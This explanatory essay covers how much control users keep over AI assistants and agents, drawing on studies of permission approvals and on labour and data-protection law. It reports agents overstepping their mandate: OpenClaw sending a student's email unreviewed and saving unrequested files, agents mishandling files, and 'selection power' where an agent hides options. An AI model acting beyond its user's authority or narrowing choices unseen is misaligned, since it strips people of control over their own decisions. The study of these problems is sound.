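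Refusing to follow an assistant could become harder as people come to rely on it, even though no company penalizes refusal. A person who has stopped writing difficult messages may find the next one harder to write alone, and someone who has stopped confiding in friends may feel awkward about starting again. The evidence for this is thin, since none of these studies measured people's skills before and after months of use. Still, about one conversation in 2,500 in Anthropic's data showed severe dependence, with users saying, for example, that they could not get through the day without Claude.

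Angela, a participant in Beacock and colleagues' study, had lost a parent and drifted apart from her friends and family. She described her chatbot as an adviser, a nutritionist and a big sister, and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes and leave her partner. She could close the app at any time, but she would have had few people to ask instead.

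## Who decides when an assistant can act on its own?

The Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted pressed "send" themselves. An agentic assistant with access to their email could have sent the messages for them. Users of such an assistant have to judge both whether a suggestion is good and whether the assistant should act on it without asking. They can decide the latter in advance, by defining what the assistant may do on its own, or case by case, by answering its requests for approval.

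### A work trip to Berlin

Suppose a sales manager in Manchester types, "Book me a cheap trip to the client meeting in Berlin on the 14th." The meeting starts at 11 a.m. The assistant can use her email, calendar and company card.

| Step | What the assistant does | What it settles without asking her |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets the goal | Takes "cheap" to mean the lowest total price, so it plans a 6 a.m. flight and no hotel | That saving £120 on a hotel matters more than a night's sleep |
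| Narrows the options | Finds 40 ways to get there and shows three, all leaving that morning | That she won't consider flying the evening before |
| Makes provisional commitments | Reserves a seat until 6 p.m. and tells the client when she will land | That she is going, and roughly when |
| Asks for approval | Shows the price and a "Confirm" button, which also accepts a no-refund rule | Which parts of the plan she reviews, and how long she has |
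| Assigns tasks | Tells her to enter her passport details by 5 p.m. and leave home at 3:40 a.m. | How she will spend part of her week |

She explicitly delegated only the booking, but by the end the assistant is giving her deadlines. Each step is defensible on its own, and asking her about every one would have left her with about as much work as booking the trip herself.

The narrowing of the options is the easiest step to miss, because people can't object to the omission of a flight they never saw. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), who work at the Santander bank's AI lab, use the term "selection power" for an agent's influence over which options it generates, which it shows and how it presents them. They argue that checks on an agent's final action do little to limit this power. A check against the company's travel policy, for instance, could pass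 all three morning flights. Their argument is about regulated fields such as finance, and they imagine an agent that exploits every gap in the rules to pursue its own objective. On the Berlin trip, an assistant with no such objective could still leave out a suitable flight because it misunderstood the word "cheap".

The provisional commitments make it harder to refuse the plan. Suppose the evening flight costs the same as the early one and a good night's sleep is worth £150 to her. After paying £120 for the hotel, she would be £30 better off flying the evening before. But the client has now offered to collect her from the airport in the morning. Changing the plan means a new search and an awkward email, which she would pay £40 to avoid. Nobody set a penalty for refusing, but she confirms the early flight because of work the assistant had already done for her.

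Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People don't necessarily lose control when they leave the "how" to the agent. Those who knew their subject well set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

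The same division may suit travel less well. Most programmers don't care which command an agent uses to run a test. The departure time is also part of "how" to get to Berlin, but it is what the sales manager cares about most.

### What do people regret handing over?

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could act without asking. It can run commands, write files and send messages. The students had all used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they used it for five everyday tasks with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated it after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

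| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 raised this as a concern. Pochampally and colleagues call their reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret over what the agent did on its own authority, even when it did the job well. In a milder case, during the planning task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

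Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want an agent to ask first when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. High stakes alone did not make the students want more control. Submitting the wrong assignment could have had the worst consequences, but they were no keener for the agent to ask first in that task than in the low-stakes ones. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check before doing anything.

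That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of those two features from that of the email task's other differences. The email was also the least successful task, so participants may have lost some trust because the email was weaker. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and 20 students from one department are a narrow sample.

Whether OpenClaw exceeded its authority is also debatable. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still wanted "a guardrail" so that a person could review it first. People can sincerely ask for an email to be sent and still expect to read it beforehand. They may not realize where they wanted to be consulted until the agent has passed that point, which makes it hard to write a good mandate in advance.

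Eighteen of the 20 students thought the agent was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 thought it was more capable. None of them ruled out using it.

### How often do people say yes?

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, but so would someone who rejected three at random. To tell these reviewers apart, we need to know which requests were dangerous.

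Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The company published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

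People are less compliant with Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans may need changing more often than individual commands, but they are also easier to judge because they describe the work in words. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear; some cases involved both. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

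Experienced users are less likely to approve each action individually. According to notes on jc-aiwiki, a February 2026 Anthropic report found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

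Programmers also become more lenient as they review more finished work from agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also left fewer comments. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

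### Fatigue, trust or supervision by exception?

People may approve so much because they are tired of prompts, because the agent has earned their trust, or because they now supervise by exception, watching for trouble instead of checking each step. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes supervision by exception as normal practice among software engineers, who stay nearby, "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved".

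The case for fatigue rests mainly on the testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Evidence from working programmers also fits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure was one factor in how closely they checked. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

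Yu and colleagues also favour habit over trust, because the reviewers who approved more commented less. They think people who had rationally come to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as closely. This argument is less convincing, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so we would expect fewer comments if the agents had improved. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

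The rise in interruptions is better evidence for supervision by exception, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual. The figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments. Supervision by exception also works only while somebody is watching, so a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight has to look for the exceptions the next morning.

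The explanations probably apply to different kinds of approval. Fatigue seems most likely when people face a long run of similar prompts, and supervision by exception when experienced people deliberately turn the prompts off. Warranted trust may underlie both, and we could only measure it by checking how often the approved work turned out well. Users can keep a right to refuse that they seldom use, like the warehouse supervisors who could overrule a figure but rarely had time to look into it.

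Setting rules in advance does not necessarily help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users had written blocked fewer cases of overreach than individual approvals or automated review. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

For many users, software now answers most of an assistant's permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for Claude Code on most paid plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It may well prevent more accidents than tired people would. But a safety check has little reason to stop an action that is unwelcome but not dangerous, such as booking a 6 a.m. flight to Berlin.

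### Is an approval request like a timed offer?

A user facing a permission prompt may not know what they are agreeing to, like an Uber driver offered a ride in 2015. The user has often seen dozens of similar prompts that day. Both the driver and the user may say yes just to keep the work moving. In the Berlin example, the user also has a deadline, because the seat reservation expires at 6 p.m.

But the user can usually refuse without lasting harm. Refusing a ride can keep an Uber driver's acceptance rate down long afterwards, whereas a user who rejects a command normally loses only a little time. The user also sets the goal. The sales manager can decide at any point to join the meeting by video instead, and the assistant should then work towards that. Drivers can't tell Uber's matching software to aim for a profitable hour.

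Users can also usually stop the agent. Closing the program may leave a job half done, which is a smaller loss than the evening's income a driver gives up by logging off. But users cannot stop actions the agent has already completed, such as sending the message to the client, or work it continues while they are away.

If the user does nothing, an agent that has to ask first will wait, while one with automatic approval will continue, as in the "AI mode" for delivery riders in South Korea. But those riders are worse off if they switch the mode off, while a Claude user who turns off automatic approval just gets the prompts back.

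### When refusing needs a reason

The user's advantages are less secure at work. Suppose the sales manager's company expects staff to accept the assistant's itinerary and requires anyone who books something else to explain why. The software and the "Confirm" button are the same, but the company now sets part of the goal, and she can no longer refuse without giving a reason.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, describe how workers' needs change with the role an AI system plays. One of them, Min Kyung Lee, also led the 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. They interviewed 16 US workers, for about an hour and a half each, and found three roles:

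- **Assistant.** In healthcare, software flagged possible problems on scans or suggested diagnoses, and doctors made the decision. They wanted help with checking its output, including warnings about when it was likely to be wrong. Experts wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller reasons.
- **Arbiter.** In banking, software approved or refused loans, and staff had to tell the customer. They wanted reasons they could pass on and some way to correct a decision that ignored, for example, a bankruptcy caused by medical bills. One loan officer could not explain why two friends in very similar situations had received different answers.
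- **Manager.** In restaurants, recruitment and supply chains, software assigned work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. Workers wanted to see patterns over time, such as why the same colleague was always at the bar. They also missed talking to human managers, who could explain things or make an exception.

A recruiting director said that after the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Lee and colleagues warn of an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which the software makes the decision but the worker is still held responsible for it. This problem was clearest among bank staff. The sales manager could face it too if she arrives in Berlin exhausted and her boss blames her for a poor presentation.

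The finding about managers follows partly from how the categories were defined. Lee and colleagues counted a recommendation system as a manager only if staff were expected to follow it and had to justify departing from it. Each role came from a single sector, so doctors' greater freedom may be due as much to their profession as to the software. Many of the systems were scheduling or loan software rather than agents in the technical sense.

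### Do AI agents already manage people?

The best-known cases from 2026 are demonstrations by one company, Andon Labs. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, uses an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. AI Directory reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone without telling them it was an AI, and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs called the shop a controlled experiment that it did not expect to make money.

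In August, Luna was involved in dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna had also needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. Given the reminder and the human review, it is weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted, but it does show that a person's job can depend on an agent's recommendation that somebody else approves.

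In Stockholm, another Andon Labs agent, Mona, runs a café. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Mona was worse at buying food. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff thought the eggs would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" on a shelf in view of customers.

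These workers are in a much safer position than most people under algorithmic management. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff, guarantees their pay, and has said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." The baristas could also see that an order for eggs made no sense, whereas an Amazon picker can rarely tell whether a long walk is necessary. The demonstrations show that current agents can do many of a manager's tasks, but they provide little evidence of how an ordinary employer would treat staff who disagreed with an agent.

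In ordinary businesses, AI tends to direct people less visibly. Scheduling software assigned stations to the restaurant workers Lee and colleagues interviewed, and someone came in once a week to check that they were following it. Their employer had made following the software part of the job, without giving any AI the title of manager.

### Who decides what any agent can do?

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) argue in *Agentic AI* that other people often make the important decisions before a user chooses an agent's settings, when they determine what agents in general can do. An agent that works for its user may have to act against a platform's interests, for example by hiding its adverts or comparing its prices with a rival's. The platform can ban such agents or change the technology they rely on.

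Ad blockers are the clearest of the paper's four historical cases. Volunteers kept public lists of adverts to block, and anyone who disagreed with a list could copy it and start another. In 2019, Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system that limited the number and complexity of the rules a blocker could apply. Google cited security and speed, and did not ban any blocker. But it is also the largest seller of the adverts that Chrome's own standards regulate, so it had an interest in the outcome.

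Spam filters had a different history. Volunteers once ran shared blocklists and argued about them in public. Large email providers replaced these with private systems trained on their own data. Inboxes improved a great deal, but users lost most of their ability to challenge what counted as spam. Gamba and colleagues' main conclusion, drawn from this contrast, is that a technology can serve individuals better while users as a group lose their say over how it works. Their other cases are recommendation systems, which platforms controlled from the start, and automated investment advisers.

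They see the same thing beginning with AI agents. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and gave to an industry foundation in December 2025. Anyone can read the standard and propose changes, but a board of large member companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. Users' organisations have no formal place on the board. Most people also use agents hosted by a company, which decides which services the agent may contact. If the company leaves out a rail operator, the assistant won't offer the train to Berlin, however well it understands what the traveller wants.

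There are reasons to doubt parts of this forecast. The standard is openly licensed, so people can still run their own agents. Ad blockers still work fully in Firefox, which suggests that competition can preserve some choices, although users have to switch browsers to benefit. For most people, better filtering may also have been worth the loss of public blocklists. Gamba and colleagues ask whether users will have power over agents, not whether that power would always be good.

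This argument applies directly to work platforms. A driver might like an agent that watches Uber and Lyft at once, works out what each trip would earn per hour, and declines anything below a chosen rate. It could do this before an offer expired, and the driver would control it. But the apps would have to let outside software read and answer their offers, and a company that wants drivers to accept more trips has little reason to allow that.

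## How do courts and laws tell advice from instruction?

Companies often write in their contracts that people are free to refuse, and courts then have to decide whether that is true. The cases are usually about another question, such as who counts as a worker or whether a computer made a decision, but to answer it judges have had to work out when people aren't really free to refuse.

### A right to refuse, with a penalty

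In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered whether two test claimants, the drivers Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, were "workers", who have a right under UK law to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's contract described drivers as independent businesses and Uber as their booking agent. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, refused to start from the contract, because Uber's lawyers had drafted it and drivers had no practical chance to negotiate.

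Uber argued that drivers could decline as many requests as they liked, and that the only consequence of repeated refusals was a ten-minute exclusion from the app. The court replied that people with a right to turn down work can still be workers if they have to do some minimum amount. It found that the acceptance rate Uber enforced set that minimum. A driver could refuse any particular trip, but had to be generally willing to take trips while logged on.

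Uber also said it logged drivers off because they might have left the app running by accident. Lord Leggatt pointed out that this didn't explain why they then had to wait ten minutes to log back on. An internal Uber document had called the exclusion a "penalty", and he compared its economic effect to docking an employee's pay. Courts can apply the same reasoning well beyond ride-hailing by comparing a measure with the reason a company gives for it. Any part of the measure that the reason doesn't explain may be there to discourage refusal.

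The court accepted that refusals delay passengers but thought this irrelevant, because a system with a sound commercial purpose can still put drivers in a subordinate position.

The court took a similar view of recommended routes and ratings. Drivers could depart from a recommended route, but they bore the financial risk if the passenger complained. Hotel booking sites also collect ratings, but they publish them to help customers choose, and the hotels set their own prices. Uber's passengers couldn't choose a driver by rating, and Uber used the scores internally to decide which drivers to keep.

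The court weighed the penalty for refusing trips together with four other aspects of Uber's control, and the penalty alone might not have decided the case. The court called Uber's power over fares "of major importance". It left open how to treat time drivers spend waiting with several apps running, because it had seen no evidence of a rival app in London in 2016.

Uber responded that the ruling covered only a small group of drivers from that year, and that drivers could now see the price and destination of each trip, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*. A month later, Uber began giving its UK drivers the minimum wage and holiday pay, but counted only the time after they accepted a trip as working time. It is unclear how a court would treat a lost reward, such as the extra 5% for higher-tier drivers in the United States. Lord Leggatt looked at economic effects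 rather than labels, so calling the money a bonus probably wouldn't settle the question.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more cautious in January 2026, when it declined to class all Uber drivers in the Netherlands as employees, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2026). Some drivers had sided with Uber and argued that they were entrepreneurs. WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context* explains that a driver's employment status in the Netherlands depends on how independently they work. Two drivers could therefore receive the same request on the same app and have different rights.

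### When does a score count as a decision?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. It doesn't lend money, so it could say it only advised the banks. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, SCHUFA explained in outline how its scores worked but kept the weighting secret.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions about people. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute over SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was about whether a credit score counts as a decision, since the scoring was clearly automated and being refused a loan was clearly significant.

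In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, could say it had decided nothing, while the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

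Like the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, "almost all cases" doesn't show whether a loan officer weighs the score or simply accepts it. The Court's test is still sensible for protecting applicants, who need to know what is in the score either way, but it is less useful for deciding whether the officer was taking advice or following orders.

The effect on the person can be modest. In a later case, decided by the same court in February 2025, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

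### When is a human reviewer more than a rubber stamp?

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the software and the outcome. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such an arrangement in three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hail company.

Uber had deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under internal rules requiring them to consider other facts as well. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, but according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the appeal court did so for only one driver. For the other three, Uber hadn't shown how its staff influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had asked for the drivers' side of the story. The court found real human involvement plausible in the fourth case because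 that driver had been to an interview before losing his account.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and the decision on whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as Fountain Court (2023) translates it. A member of Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, advised the drivers' lawyer.

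European regulators' guidelines describe a meaningful reviewer as someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An interview with a driver is only indirect evidence of that authority and competence, because the interviewer may have no power to restore the driver's account.

The drivers also wanted to know how the software worked. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, among other decisions, met the legal test, so drivers could ask about the logic behind them. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court thought these concerns could justify withholding some details, but not all of them.

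However, it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The limit also means that a company that adds a genuine reviewer may no longer owe the driver an explanation of the score on the reviewer's screen.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Sterling's *Dutch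 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review.

All this concerns losing access to the app. WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, wants the automated setting of pay and allocation of trips treated as prohibited decisions too. If it succeeds, Article 22 would apply to the offers as well as to the punishment for refusing them.

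### What does the Platform Work Directive require?

The EU adopted Directive 2024/2831 in October 2024 to protect people who work through apps. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Directive leaves the meaning of "direction and control" to national law, taking into account the Court of Justice's rulings, so countries may still define it differently.

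Its rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. They cover systems that "take or support" significant decisions, which avoids much of the argument over whether software decided or merely advised. The main duties are:

- **Information.** Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use and the main factors those systems take into account.
- **Human decisions.** Only a person may restrict, suspend or close an account, or take a decision that does equivalent harm.
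- **Review.** People can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform has two weeks to answer a request for review.
- **Oversight.** Platforms must assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who oversee the systems need the training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so.

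The last protection would have suited the Amazon managers in Poland who damaged their careers by siding with workers, but it covers only digital labour platforms, not ordinary warehouses.

It doesn't yet reach most platforms either. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into effect, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status.

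*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, puts the count at three, not including Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on it against a company until Germany passes a law. The GDPR applies directly, which is why drivers have relied on it so heavily.

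### Quotas and "robo bosses" in the United States

Several American states have addressed the problem in laws on warehouse quotas. California's law, in force since 2022, counts a required speed or number of tasks as a quota only if a worker who misses it "may suffer an adverse employment action." Large warehouse employers must describe each quota and the possible penalties in writing, and may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom. Workers can ask for their own speed data, and if the employer punishes them within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

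In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged people against their colleagues' performance. A standard that shifts with colleagues' performance can be harder to meet than a fixed one, because nobody knows during the shift how much will be enough. If Amazon's reading of the definition of a quota were right, a company could avoid the duty to disclose by making its standard less predictable.

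Broader bills have had less success. In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools. A No Robot Bosses Act introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2023 did not pass.

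California's privacy regulator has written much of the same idea into its own rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including decisions about pay and dismissal. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European guidelines but more explicit about the need for information besides the output, without which a reviewer who sees only a fraud score, for example, can hardly do more than agree with it.

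### Would these rules cost workers their flexibility?

The law doesn't require platforms to schedule shifts for drivers who count as workers, although platforms argue that worker status would force them to. The UK Supreme Court noted that people can be free to work or not, as casual waiters and fruit pickers often are, and still have employment rights while they work. The economic concern is more serious, because a company that has to pay for waiting time has a reason to limit how many people can wait. New York City takes waiting time into account in its minimum pay rules for ride-hail drivers, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps when demand was low. The companies chose that response, but it still reduced drivers' freedom to set their own hours.

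Human review costs money. If a platform's software flags 50,000 accounts a year and a proper review with a phone call takes an hour, the platform needs about 30 full-time staff to do the reviews. Uber could easily afford them, but a small competitor might struggle. Passengers are also safer if a dangerous driver is suspended quickly. A temporary block followed by a prompt review would provide much of that protection, though a driver wrongly blocked for a week would still lose a week's income.

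Aloisi and De Stefano (2025) have the opposite worry. In *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation*, they argue that existing safeguards are ill-equipped for algorithmic management, and criticise an "illusion of procedural compliance". A company might hire the 30 reviewers, give them a few minutes for each case and record that a human had decided. Courts can detect this only if they ask for evidence of what the reviewers did and how often they changed the result, which was missing in Amsterdam.

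### Do any of these rules reach a personal assistant?

Three things tend to matter across these laws: what happens to people who refuse, how much weight the output carries, and whether anyone has real power to change it. The table applies these criteria to an Uber driver and to two people from earlier sections: the sales manager whose employer expects her to accept the assistant's itinerary, and the user who asks Claude what to write to an ex-partner.

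| | Consequence of refusing | Weight of the output | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber driver in London, 2016 | Warnings, then a ten-minute exclusion | High: Uber sets the fare and chooses the trip | Can decline single trips, but not raise the fare |
| Sales manager | Has to justify her choice | High, if staff nearly always comply | Some, if her employer accepts her reasons |
| Claude user | None imposed by the company | Often high | Complete, at least until the message goes out |

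Employment law clearly covers the sales manager, but it allows her employer to tell her which flight to take. An unwelcome flight is unlikely to count as a significant effect under Article 22. Her position would change if the firm fed her refusals into an automated score that decided her bonus. The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk and requires human oversight by people who can disregard or override the output. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

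In the Claude user's case, no employer is involved. The user may follow the assistant's suggestions in almost all cases, as the bank followed SCHUFA's scores, but the bank was deciding about somebody else. Article 22 protects people from being subject to automated decisions, so it probably doesn't cover decisions that users make about their own lives, and no court appears to have applied it to them. The article could still apply when a company uses an assistant to decide something about a customer, such as when a bank's chatbot turns down a loan.

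Consumer law is a better fit because it doesn't require an employer or a formal decision. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits undue influence, which it defines as exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. It also treats onerous obstacles to cancelling or switching as a sign of an aggressive practice. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission took the view that the directive also protects the decision whether to keep using a service. Companion apps whose messages make users feel guilty for saying goodbye could therefore fall within the directive. The guidance isn't binding, and a regulator would have to show that such messages would sway the average user, or the average member of a vulnerable group that they target.

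The same directive requires traders to disclose payments for a higher place in search results. If a hotel pays to appear first in a chatbot's recommendations, the company that runs the chatbot should probably have to say so, though the drafters were thinking of lists rather than conversations. The rule would be much harder to apply to a model that recommends one hotel more often because of its training, when nobody has paid for the ranking.

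EU law also deals with some defaults. If a seller pre-ticks the box for an extra, such as travel insurance, and the customer doesn't untick it, the seller can't charge for the extra. This rule protects customers from the seller's defaults but not from those of their own assistant. If an agentic assistant booking a holiday ticks the insurance box itself, the seller may reasonably think the customer has consented. The dispute is then about whether the assistant exceeded its mandate, which the rule on pre-ticked boxes doesn't cover.

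The AI Act goes further in one respect, by banning some kinds of influence whatever the product. Companies may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a traveller to a hotel that costs $20 more probably wouldn't count as significant harm, even if it happened millions of times, unless regulators could add the losses together.

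These rules have little to do with ordinary deference, where a user trusts sincere advice that turns out to be wrong. A Canadian tribunal decided a simple case of this kind in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. But the chatbot was describing the airline's own rules, so its answer could be shown to be wrong. Someone who regrets sending a message to an ex-partner on an assistant's advice would find it very hard to prove that the advice was negligent.

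Financial regulation is much stricter about advice that people are free to ignore. When US regulators decide whether a broker has made a "recommendation", they ask whether the communication could reasonably be seen as a call to action and would be likely to influence the investor to trade. The more closely the communication is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to count. The broker must then act in the customer's best interest, even though the customer can refuse without penalty. A chatbot that knows someone's savings, debts and retirement plans can give advice that is just as personal, but the rule applies to brokers, and a company that offers a general-purpose assistant usually isn't one.

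## How can an assistant leave decisions with its user?

Few of these laws protect someone who freely follows a chatbot's advice, so the companies that design the assistant largely determine how much that person decides. User authority covers everything from setting the goal to stopping the work, and a design can protect one part while neglecting another. For example, an assistant that asks permission before every step lets its user refuse at any time, but it may still be working towards the wrong goal.

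Designers have little research to guide them, even on workplace AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with AI and found direct evidence on who has the authority to decide in only 14. The failures of work platforms suggest many remedies, but researchers have tested only a few.

### Setting the goal

The sales manager who asked for a "cheap" trip to Berlin got a 6 a.m. flight because her assistant took the word to mean the lowest total price. If it had told her this interpretation before searching, she could have corrected it in a few words. Better still, it could have asked whether she would pay £120 for a hotel to avoid the early start. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, recommends settling the most important doubts about a user's goals in advance and avoiding unnecessary questions.

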